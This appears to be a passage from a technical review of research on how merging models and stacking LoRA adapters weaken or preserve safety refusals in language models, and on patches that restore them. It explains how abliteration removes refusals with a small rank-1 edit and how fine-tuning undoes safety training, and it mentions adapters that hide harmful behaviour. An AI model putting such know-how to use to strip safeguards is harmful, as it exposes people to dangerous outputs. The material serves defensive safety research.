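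In the invented Heron family, the behavior of a merge of Heron-PT and Heron-Tales might depend on which maker trained longer or with a higher learning rate. The size of a weight change is only a rough guide to its effect on behavior, though, because an edit that removes refusals can be very small.

### When one parent prevails

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, cite an early finding by Hammoud and colleagues (2024) that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. In their own experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google. One was trained on about 9,000 examples to rate how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, and the other was trained on 262,000 examples to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two with equal weights, and the merged model behaved more like the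 one trained to refuse.

| Model | Correct harm ratings | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Rating model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merge by averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merge by SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merge by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merge by DARE and TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

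Every merged model refused more than 81% of the jailbreaks, although the midpoint between the parents' refusal rates is about 44%. The merged models also lost almost all of their ability to rate harm.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the lengths of the task vectors. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, and the refusing model's vector was four to five times as long in every layer. TIES favors large changes, so when the vectors conflicted in sign, it used the refusing model's sign 73.5% of the time. SLERP gave almost the same result as averaging because the two models' weights were so nearly parallel that the arc between them was almost a straight line.

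Length doesn't fully explain the merges' low accuracy. When the researchers retrained the refusing model on only 9,000 examples, its largest changes became much rarer, but three of the four merges still rated no more than 10.5% of prompts correctly. The merge made with DARE and TIES rated 20.0% correctly, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. Even 20.0% accuracy is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four equally common levels.

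A model that does worse than chance probably isn't giving ratings for many prompts. The merges may therefore still recognize harm but no longer answer in the required format. Averaging the rating model with the original Gemma would be a useful control. If the ratings disappeared there too, halving the changes from fine-tuning would be enough to explain the loss, without competition from refusals.

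The rating model almost never refuses, but probably because it answers every prompt with a rating, so it isn't a typical uncensored model. The experiment shows that refusals can survive a merge with a model that lacks them, but not how well they survive a merge with one whose maker deliberately removed them. Konstanta-7B, a public merge that Lin and colleagues tested, was somewhat closer to its more refusing parent.

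### Dilution among five parents

Merging many models may weaken refusals more than merging a few. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained five specialists from each of three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, one each for mathematics, code, instruction-following, multilingual tasks and safety. They saved each specialist at several points, from a quarter to five times the training length that gave the lowest error on held-out examples. They then merged all five and tested the result on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

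The table gives refusal rates for the largest models, which have four billion parameters.

| Merging method | 0.25× best length | 1× | 3× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 24.0% | 25.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 49.0% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| TIES | 51.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| DARE and TIES | 50.0% | 53.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Greedy soup | 22.5% | 23.0% | 17.0% | 7.0% |

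TIES reached 68.5%, while simple averaging never exceeded 25.5%, probably because averaging five models reduces each specialist's changes to a fifth of their size. If one weight is 0.10 higher in the safety specialist and almost unchanged in the other four, averaging raises it by only about 0.02. TIES discards the four small changes before it averages, so the full 0.10 can survive. Kozodoi and colleagues similarly suggest that the safety specialist's update is localized and that TIES preserves it.

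The paper gives no refusal rates for the original Qwen model or the unmerged safety specialist, so it isn't clear where the refusals came from. Some may have come from the original model, since the TIES merge already refused about half the requests when its specialists had been trained for only a quarter of their best training length. If so, part of TIES's advantage would be that it disturbs existing refusals less.

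The benefit of longer training is also less general than the researchers suggest. At two billion parameters, the refusal rate under TIES fell from 36.0% at the best training length to 16.5% at three times that length. The published rates are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that each merge was tested on about 200 requests. With a sample that size, chance could produce a difference of about 10 points between two merges, so the gap between TIES and averaging is convincing but many smaller gaps are not.

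Greedy soup adds a specialist model only if doing so improves the merged model's score on held-out tasks. The low refusal rates of its merged models may result from leaving out the safety specialist when that model lowers accuracy. A hobbyist who keeps whichever merge scores highest on a leaderboard, without testing whether it still refuses, could lose refusals in the same way.

### Blending a chat model with its pretrained parent

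People also merge an instruction-tuned model with the pretrained model it came from. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this because blending some of the pretrained weights back in reduces the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. They also measured safety as the instruction-tuned share rose from 0% to 100%. They used ToxiGen, a test concerning toxic language about social groups, on which higher scores are safer.

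| Instruction-tuned share | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (pretrained) | 43.2 | 60.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 100% (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 82.8 |

Merging a small share of the pretrained model back into the instruction-tuned model removed most of the safety gain. When the instruction-tuned model's share was 90%, Gemma kept only about a third of the gain and Qwen kept none. A Gemma merge with the same share still followed instructions almost as well as the instruction-tuned model (76.2% against 77.1%), so testing only its usefulness would probably not reveal the problem.

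Hu and colleagues' results don't support their claim that merging a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version adds no new risk. They call the pretrained model a "safety floor" because it is already public and, they argue, any such merge is at least as safe. But all nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges scored 1.0 to 2.6 points above it on a test of hazardous knowledge, where higher is worse. These differences are small and have no error bars. Neighboring merges are also nearly the same model, so nine similar results are weaker evidence than nine independent ones.

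The arithmetic of merging doesn't guarantee that a merge's behavior falls between that of its parents. The paper's main finding is that some merges are more accurate than both parents, and a merge could exceed both in harmful abilities for the same reason. A pretrained model that answers harmful questions but follows instructions badly (Gemma's scored 19.4%) may also be less useful to a criminal than a merge that follows them well. Anyone can already download the pretrained model, but that doesn't make every merge at least as safe. Neither test measured refusals, so the experiment can't show how quickly refusals disappear along the same path.

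### Merging to add or restore refusals

If a merge can spread permissiveness, it can also spread refusals. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduces a method called MergeAlign, which uses task arithmetic with both λs set to 1:

merged weights = θ₀ + (θ_domain − θ₀) + (θ_aligned − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is a pretrained model, θ_domain is a specialist model made from it, and θ_aligned is the instruction-tuned version of θ₀. The researchers tested this on Llama-3-8B with specialist models in medicine and finance. The safety columns show the share of safe replies to 659 prompts from a red-teaming dataset (requests people wrote to provoke harmful replies) and 3,021 from BeaverTails, another safety dataset.

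| Model | Subject score | Red-team prompts | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical specialist | 61.4 | 29.7% | 67.8% |
| Medical merge | 61.3 | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| Finance specialist | 74.5 | 53.0% | 79.7% |
| Finance merge | 74.1 | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 (medicine), 70.8 (finance) | 98.8% | 99.3% |

The merges were about as safe as Meta's instruction-tuned model and kept nearly all of the specialists' skill. This is strong evidence that a merge can be safe even when one of its parent models is permissive. Adding at full strength seems to matter, because lower values of λ gave worse results. SLERP merges of the same models were less safe, at about 92% on the red-team prompts.

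Merging took only three to four minutes on a single graphics processor, but it relied on the work Meta had already put into its instruction-tuned model. The researchers also trained the medical specialist directly on preference data, using two methods. ORPO raised its BeaverTails score to between 81% and 90%, while DPO left it almost unchanged at 68.5%. They used only 7,000 examples, so the experiment compares merging with modest safety training rather than with Meta's.

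MergeAlign worked on a programming model but lowered both the safety and the mathematical ability of a Qwen mathematics model. The researchers didn't test over-refusal, so the safer models may also needlessly refuse some harmless questions. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes combining medical expertise with safety, which for medicine includes factual accuracy and appropriate uncertainty, as an open problem. The survey also warns that subtracting a safety task vector, instead of adding it, can remove a model's safety training.

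A more selective method changes only the parts of a fine-tune that seem to have damaged safety. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, compare each layer's LoRA update, ΔW, with the change V that turned the pretrained model into the instruction-tuned one:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cosine similarity of ΔW and CΔW

The matrix C picks out the part of an update that lies in the directions safety training used. If ρ is below a threshold, usually about 0.7, the method blends that layer with the same layer of a model trained to refuse:

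new ΔW = αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

The results were best when the safe model contributed 10% to 40% in roughly half the layers. The table shows models fine-tuned on school mathematics, with harmful replies measured on the DirectHarm benchmark.

| Model | Harmful replies, original | Fine-tuned | After SafeMERGE | Math accuracy, fine-tuned | After SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
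| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

Three of the four merged models were safer than the original release. The improvement came from the extra safety training given to the model trained to refuse, which gave harmful replies to only about 1% to 7% of the requests. The method therefore requires one additional training run on 100 to 2,500 examples, though the resulting model can be reused for many fine-tunes. The researchers seem to have chosen the safe models and the thresholds using the same benchmarks as in the final comparison, so the gains on new requests may be smaller. They also did not test jailbreaks.

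On three of the four models, TIES left more harmful replies than simple blending and pulled mathematical accuracy back toward the original model's. For Qwen-2, harmful replies rose from 8.2% to 15.8% and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 60.7%. TIES preserved the most refusals in the five-parent merges by Kozodoi and colleagues, so its effect on safety seems to depend on which models it combines.

AlignMerge, the most elaborate of these methods, searches for merged weights that minimize three penalties at once. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, write the total as

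L = L_geo + λ_align L_align + λ_bud L_bud

The terms penalize distance from the parent models, movement in directions that strongly affect safe behavior, and alignment scores below a set minimum. Finding those directions requires running safety prompts through the model and calculating how the error changes with each weight, so arithmetic on the model files is not enough.

| Model (Llama-3 8B) | Toxicity rate | Helpfulness score |
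|---|---|---|
| Two task specialists | 25.8% and 24.1% | 81.6 and 82.2 |
| Safety-trained parent | 6.1% | 75.4 |
| Simple average | 22.7% | 81.1 |
| TIES | 17.6% | 80.6 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8% | 80.0 |
| MergeAlign | 10.5% | 80.3 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 81.5 |

The simple average was nearly as toxic as the specialists, while AlignMerge came close to the safety-trained parent and remained helpful. But the comparison with the other safety-aware methods is doubtful. Roy and colleagues attribute MergeAlign to Hammoud and colleagues and describe it as learning its proportions from synthetic safety data, which isn't how MergeAlign works. They also describe SafeMERGE as replacing whole layers, whereas the original blends them. AlignMerge's lead on the alignment score is also weak evidence, because the method directly optimizes that score, though not the toxicity rates.

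### Merges of merges

A merged model can be merged again. The roleplay model SwallowMaid, for example, combines six models in three rounds. If each round averages two models with no ancestors in common, three rounds can combine eight original models, each with a share of one eighth. If a merged model is instead averaged with one new model each round, the last model added has a share of one half after three rounds, and the first two have one eighth each. The order of merging therefore affects the result even when the original models are the same.

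An ancestor can also enter by more than one route. Averaging models A and B and then averaging the result with A gives

½(½A + ½B) + ½A = ¾A + ¼B

A is then both a parent and a grandparent of the final model. With TIES, ancestors have no fixed shares in the final model, because each round keeps or discards changes according to their size and sign.

A model with a small share of the weights can still have a large influence. Suppose a grandparent has a task vector of length 4 and a share of one quarter, while the newest parent has a task vector of length 1 and a share of one half. The grandparent then contributes a change of length 1, and the newest parent contributes one of length 0.5.

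Repeated averaging can also undo what individual makers did. If eight fine-tunes of one release have perpendicular task vectors of equal length, their average is 1/√8, or about 35%, as far from the release as each fine-tune is. If one of the eight had its refusals removed by abliteration and the others were intact, the average would keep seven eighths of the component that the edit deleted, so the merged model might refuse again. But averaging preserves changes that all eight share, so if every maker's training had weakened refusals in the same direction, the merged model would retain that loss in full.

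These calculations describe weights, but the experiments above show that refusals don't change in simple proportion to weights. The most relevant research on repeated merging concerns task skills. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) compares this process to artificial selection, with users preserving the abilities they want by choosing which models to merge in each round, as breeders choose pairs for desirable traits. This selection protects refusals only if someone tests for them or they happen to accompany the chosen skills. Researchers could test the effect on refusals directly by merging the same models, including one without refusals, in several orders and measuring harmful compliance and over-refusal after every round.

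## Experiments on sharing and stacking LoRA adapters

Merging combines complete models, but many makers publish only a LoRA adapter for users to add to a model they already have. A user can load several adapters from different makers at once, in a combination that possibly nobody has tested.

### What an adapter file contains

An adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

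adapted weights = W + sBA

The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. The factor s sets the strength of the correction. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A contain 32,768 numbers each, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% as many as W.

The product BA has an entry for every weight in W, so a small file can still change the whole matrix. The rank limits the pattern of the changes, since every row of BA is a combination of the same eight rows of A. *LoRA on the Go* (2025), which presents a method for selecting adapters automatically, argues that this limit reduces the risk of large conflicts between adapters. The limit does little to protect refusals, because abliteration removes most of them by changing each matrix by a matrix of rank 1, and even the smallest adapter can hold an edit of that rank.

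### Adding, training in sequence and folding

A user who loads two separately trained adapters gets

W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

The order doesn't matter, and the user can weaken either adapter by lowering its s. The software has to add the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, because (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) would also include B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither maker trained.

*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways that adding two adapters' corrections can go wrong. If the corrections point in nearly the same direction, the combined change is about twice as large as either maker intended, and if they point in opposite directions, they partly cancel. Two corrections can also interfere when they are nearly perpendicular, because one adapter changes the internal activations that the other receives as input.

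Training adapters in sequence produces the same formula but a different second adapter. Its maker trains it with the first adapter already in place, so it fits the changed model. If a user later removes the first adapter, the second is applied to weights it was never trained on.

Folding means calculating the sum once and saving the result as an ordinary weight matrix. The model then behaves as it did with the adapter loaded separately, apart from rounding. Anyone who has the original W can subtract it to find the total change. If the maker folded in two adapters, no one can tell from the total alone how much each contributed.

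### Moving an adapter to a descendant

A fine-tuned descendant's matrices have the same shapes as its ancestor's, so an adapter for one will usually load on the other without an error. In the invented Heron family, a user could load the firm's customer-service adapter on Heron itself, even though the firm trained it on a merged model.

The correction BA would be the same, but its effect could differ. Consider two successive layers with weights W₁ and W₂, ignoring the nonlinear step between them. If an adapter adds a correction U to the second layer, it contributes UW₁x to the output for an input x. In a descendant whose maker changed the first layer by D, the contribution becomes

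U(W₁ + D)x = UW₁x + UDx

The adapter's maker never saw the effect of the last term, UDx. It may be harmless, or it may alter features involved in refusing. The term should usually be small if the descendant is a light fine-tune, but a hub record that lists the same ancestor for both models doesn't show how large D is.

None of the experiments below moves an adapter from an original release to a descendant and measures refusals on both, so the size of this effect is unknown. In the chains that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested, each adapter was trained on the model that received it.

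### How two small losses could add up to a large one

Two adapters that each leave a model's refusals intact might still weaken them when combined. Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score and refuses whenever the score is above zero. A harmful request scores 3, and each adapter lowers the score by 2. The model still refuses with either adapter alone, because the score is 1, but it answers with both, because the score falls to −1.

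Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the scores of many harmful requests follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and that each adapter lowers every score by 1.

| Adapters loaded | Mean score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 99.9% |
| One | 2 | 97.7% |
| Two | 1 | 84.1% |
| Three | 0 | 50.0% |

Either adapter alone lowers the refusal rate by about 2 percentage points, which a test with 100 requests could easily miss. Together they lower it by almost 16. Similarly, if an earlier fine-tune has already lowered a descendant's mean score to 2, an adapter that would lower the original release's refusal rate by 2 points lowers the descendant's by almost 14.

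*RefusalGuard* offers some support for this view. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how strongly harmful requests activated the internal features associated with refusal, on a scale where the original model scores 1.

| Training step | Strength of refusal features | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.85 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 23% |
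| 700 | 0.73 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 41% |

The first drop, of 0.07, came with a 4-point rise in successful requests, while the last, of only 0.05, came with a 10-point rise. The same loss of the internal signal therefore did more damage later in training, as would happen near a threshold. But this was a single training run that used a fine-tuning method other than LoRA, and other internal measures were changing at the same time.

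A single score also oversimplifies refusal, which the same researchers represent with several directions in the model's activations. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama on examples of refusals and found that its refusals largely persisted after they removed the one direction they had extracted. Adapters can increase refusals as well as reduce them. In *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025), for example, one version of a safety adapter made the model decline ordinary prompts.

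### What a single adapter does to refusals

An adapter trained to remove a large model's refusals can eliminate nearly all of them. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), the adapted 70B model refused only 5 of 520 harmful questions from the AdvBench benchmark. The researchers counted refusals by searching for common refusal phrases, so the figure is weak evidence of the answers' quality.

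*RefusalGuard* uses ordinary LoRA fine-tuning as a baseline for its own method, so it reports the effects of both harmful and harmless data. The table gives the range of refusal rates across three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench).

| Model | Adapter's training data | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 harmful examples | 22–29% |
| Gemma-2-2B | School mathematics | 54–61% |
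| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 harmful examples | 25–31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | School mathematics | 61–66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical questions | 62–67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General instructions | 61–66% |

Three other models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, refused between 21% and 33% of harmful requests after training on the ten harmful examples. These comparisons don't include the untouched models. If Llama's 7% success rate at the start of the other training run is a fair guide, it originally refused about 93% of such requests. On that estimate, a harmless adapter lowered its refusal rate by roughly 26 to 33 percentage points, and the harmful one lowered it by 62 to 68.

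The "refusal rate" in these results probably overstates how often the models refused. In every LoRA result, the refusal rate and the success rate of harmful requests add up to exactly 100%, so the researchers apparently counted any reply that wasn't a successful attack as a refusal, including a confused one. The adapted models still seemed to recognize harm. After the ten harmful examples, Llama's replies scored about 0.89 out of 1 for showing awareness that a request was unsafe, even though the model refused less than a third of the requests.

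The three harmless datasets had almost the same effect on Llama, but this may not be typical. Alssum and colleagues found that the damage varied widely between harmless tasks, and that mixing harmful samples into the same tasks increased it for both Llama 2 and Mistral. An adapter's stated purpose is therefore a weak guide to its effect on refusals, particularly if its maker doesn't publish the training data.

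### Tests with more than one adapter

The three-step experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado comes closest to testing stacked ordinary adapters. Averaged over the six task orders, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.8% to 23.2% after the first adapter, and then only to 29.8% after the second.

These losses don't fit a simple version of the threshold picture. If scores are normally distributed, the first rise in compliance corresponds to a fall of 0.84 standard deviations in the mean score. A second fall of the same size would have raised compliance to about 54%, far above the 29.8% the researchers observed. Differences between tasks can't explain this, since each task came first, second and third equally often. One possible reason is that later adapters were trained on a model that had already changed and repeated some of the same changes. Adapters that strangers train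 separately on the original release could stack differently.

Testing that would require four versions of a model: with neither adapter, with each one alone and with both. If R is the refusal rate, the quantity of interest is

interaction = R(both) − R(first) − R(second) + R(neither)

An interaction of zero means that the two losses add up. In the invented example above, the interaction is 84.1 − 97.7 − 97.7 + 99.9, or about −11 points. With 400 requests for each version, chance would very rarely produce a difference that large. The experiment would also need harmless requests, to check whether the second adapter only made the model's replies less coherent.

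Tang and colleagues propose a different measure, retention, the share of an adapter's improvement that remains after another adapter is added. If a safety adapter raises refusals from 60% to 90% and a mathematics adapter lowers them to 75%, retention is 15/30, or half. Retention is useful for judging a safety adapter, but it can miss when the model loses refusals it had in the original release. A mathematics adapter and a code adapter could both keep all of their improvement while the model stops refusing. Tang and colleagues report that averaging five adapters preserved only 58.3% of the safety adapter's improvement, less than for any other subject. Their numbers come from a simulator and pilot runs, so they are predictions rather than evidence about real refusals.

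The clearest evidence that the method of combination matters comes from adapters that were unsafe to begin with. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, trained separate adapters for Mistral-7B on harmful answers in different categories, such as cybercrime and economic crime. They then froze the adapters and trained a router, a small component that chooses two adapters at each layer for each token. For an input x, a layer's output is

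Wx + w₁B₁A₁x + w₂B₂A₂x, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The router was trained on 800 safe and informative answers from GPT-4. With four adapters, there are six possible pairs at every layer, and the weights also vary, so the router can produce changes that no fixed sum of the adapters would.

GPT-4o judged whether each reply was safe and scored the safe ones from 1 to 10 on how informative they were. The table gives averages for the four categories that supplied the router's training data.

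| Model | Safe replies | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B without adapters | 16.1% | 5.4 |
| One adapter trained on the harmful and safe answers together | 9.5% | 5.8 |
| One adapter trained on the 800 safe answers | 17.5% | 1.9 |
| Four harmful adapters with a router | 83.5% | 7.5 |
| Four adapters trained on ordinary subjects, with a router | 15.7% | 2.0 |
| Four random adapters with a router | 80.5% | 1.1 |

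A model with a single adapter gave safe replies 9.5% of the time. With much the same training data, this rose to 83.5% when the researchers divided the harmful answers among four adapters and trained the router on the safe answers. In a version that used one adapter at a time, 84% of replies were safe when the router chose an adapter for each token, but the model became unsafe again when the router kept the same adapter for a whole reply.

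High safety scores need careful interpretation. The random adapters were untrained, yet the model's replies with them were almost as safe, apparently because the replies were too uninformative to do harm. Scores also depended on the judge. Across all harm categories, Claude Opus rated 36.4% of the original model's replies safe and GPT-4o rated 17.4% safe, but both judges' scores rose substantially with the router.

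Mistral-7B refused few requests even before adapters were added, so the experiment can't show whether a safety-trained model keeps its refusals when users combine ordinary adapters. It does show that testing adapters separately can make a combination look more dangerous than it is. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) demonstrates the opposite error, in which a shared adapter carries harmful behavior that stays hidden when someone tests it alone.

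### What hub records show about combinations

An adapter's record on Hugging Face can list the model its maker trained it for, but it doesn't list the other adapters that people load with it or the strengths they use. Loading adapters on a private machine creates no new public file, so the combination doesn't appear in the family tree. If the user merges the adapters into the model and uploads the result, the new model gets a record, but the uploader decides whether to mention each adapter.

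Download counts don't show whether people use adapters together. If one person downloads two adapters, each count rises by one, just as it would if two people each downloaded a different one. The hub's internal logs, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* used, distinguish between users, so they might show which adapters the same person downloaded, but they wouldn't show whether that person used them together.

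Some systems have no fixed combination of adapters to record. The method in *LoRA on the Go* weights each adapter by its relevance to the input and combines the outputs of the top 20 while the model runs. Two requests to the same system can therefore use different mixtures, so a safety test may never use the mixture that another request would trigger.

Testing every combination in advance isn't practical either. A release with 1,000 adapters has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three, even if each adapter's strength is fixed. Researchers could test the common pairs first if they knew which adapters people combine, but the public records don't include that data.

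## Experiments on preserving or restoring refusals in derivatives

If the same small change to the weights restores refusals in many separately made derivatives, their makers probably weakened the same mechanism without destroying it. But a change that makes any model more cautious would produce the same result, so researchers also need to test it on models that never lost their refusals.

### One patch for a whole family

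In *Safety Direction Adapter*, the NICT researchers tried to repair the public derivatives they had audited. They recorded the internal activations of each instruction-tuned original on harmful and harmless prompts and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, v, of length 1. For the smaller models, this required about 6,000 prompts and one to two minutes on a single graphics processor. The patch changes a weight matrix W by

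ΔW = λ v vᵀW

The patch is the abliteration edit with the opposite sign and less strength. The main version increases the matrix's output along the refusal direction by 20% (λ = 0.2) for small models and 40% for larger ones. The researchers calculated the patch once for each original release and added it to all of that release's derivatives without further training.

The table gives the average change in each group's scores. A drop in the "Excess" column means the patched models declined harmless requests more often.

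| Original release | Models patched | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The patch raised the average safety score of the small Llama models (one of which is the pretrained model, not a derivative) to 59.3, above the original's 55.8. Their unchanged general score means little, because even the original scored only 16.9 out of 100. The small Qwen derivatives gained less on safety. Their main problem before the patch was over-refusal, which the patch made slightly worse. A stronger version of the patch raised their safety score by 12.2 points but made them refuse about 95% of the harmless requests.

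The patch also raised the safety scores of the two small original releases, which had lost no safety. It therefore adds caution in general, and the gains are only weak evidence that it restores what fine-tuning removed. The evidence that the refusal mechanism survives fine-tuning is stronger. In 13 of the 19 derivatives, the refusal direction still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.86 with the original's, and in the small models, fine-tuning had changed the weights along that direction no more than chance would predict. But Sushi-Coder, one of those 13, gained an average of only 0.1 points across the four axes from the patch, despite its large safety loss.

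The formula may also explain why the patch would do little for models whose makers deliberately removed refusals. If abliteration deleted exactly the direction v, the patch would restore only a fifth of the deleted component in a small model. Averaged over the four axes, the small abliterated Llama gained 1.1 points and the large abliterated Qwen lost 2.3.

The 8.5-point gain depends heavily on how the researchers label replies. They used a majority vote of three judge models. Counting a reply as safe if any judge did so would give a gain of 26.6 points, and searching for refusal phrases would give 1.2. The researchers also derived v from the same benchmarks they used for scoring, though from different prompts, so the patch may work less well on other kinds of request.

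Two earlier methods, SafetyLock and RESTA, each raised safety by almost 6 points on the same Llama models. SafetyLock, which alters activations while the model runs, cut the score for harmless requests by 13.8 points. RESTA, which adds a safety task vector to the weights, raised that score by 1.6 points. RESTA and the NICT patch had the same average gain over the four axes, so the better choice between them depends on how much over-refusal matters to the user.

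### Training a reusable adapter

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, train their patch instead of calculating it. They start with a safe model and a copy whose safety they have deliberately weakened, then train a LoRA adapter that makes the weakened copy respond to harmful requests as the safe model does. They keep the adapter only in layers that react more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text. For each new derivative they freeze the adapter and adjust one number per layer, α, which sets its strength:

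repaired weights = derivative's weights + α × adapter's change

They tested this on five models, three of them from the Qwen family. They fine-tuned each model separately on four tasks, with 9,000 examples per task. The tasks were sorting news stories by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the tasks and three benchmarks.

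| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | With SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Average | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% |

Accuracy on the four tasks hardly changed (90.06% before the repair and 90.12% after). Most of the benefit came from the part that all four fine-tunes shared. On one benchmark, the adapter at a fixed strength lowered the success rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 49.6% to about 36%, and adjusting the strength for each task lowered it only slightly further, to 34.6%. On two benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B models repaired this way complied less often (33.8%) than those repaired with the safety-aware merging method SafeMERGE (37.8%).

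In GLM, the adapter did more than restore refusals. Fine-tuning had raised that model's success rate by only half a point, yet the adapter halved the rate. As with the NICT patch, some of the improvement is new caution. Accuracy in sorting news stories doesn't measure whether the model is also more cautious with harmless requests, and Wang and colleagues recommend checking for over-refusal.

The measured attack success rate again depends heavily on the judge. A second judge counted 80 successful attacks (3.3%) in 2,400 replies from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models, and 11 after the repair. The main judge's rate before the repair was about 43% on the full benchmarks. Both judges' results support the claim that the adapter helped, but their rates before the repair differ more than tenfold.

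### Comparing repairs with constraints on training

A maker can also try to prevent the loss of refusals during fine-tuning. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, built the SafeTune software library to compare methods that constrain fine-tuning with methods that repair the model afterward. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on up to five harmless subjects and measured the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests, which fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. Training on code lowered the rate by 64.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B but by only 0.3 for Qwen3-4B, so the subject of the training data doesn't predict how much repair a derivative needs.

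The researchers then compared three methods. Task arithmetic adds a safety task vector to the finished derivative, which takes seconds. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning but alters training updates that conflict with safety. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the finished derivative to make harmful answers less likely.

| Model and subject | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
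|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The less demanding repair was enough where the loss was small, but left the other three models scoring below their originals. The highest score in each row is 13 to 21 points above the original. Seth and colleagues warn that their average doesn't distinguish appropriate refusals from indiscriminate ones, so the highest score isn't necessarily the best repair. SafeGrad didn't damage the skills the fine-tuning was meant to teach, since scores on the mathematics and law tests were 8.9 and 10.1 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

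Most of the other training constraints tested were much less successful. Seven of them, including one designed to resist tampering, barely did better than ordinary fine-tuning and did not carry over to other model families. Each result comes from a single run, so the large gaps are more trustworthy than the order of the leading methods.

Repairs can also do harm when applied too strongly. After training on 8,000 medical consultations, Llama-3.2-3B refused 57.5% of harmful requests, down from 87.0%. A task-arithmetic patch at a fifth of full strength raised refusals to 72.0%. With the same patch at full strength, refusals fell to 13.5% and accuracy on a medical exam fell from about 51% to 21%.

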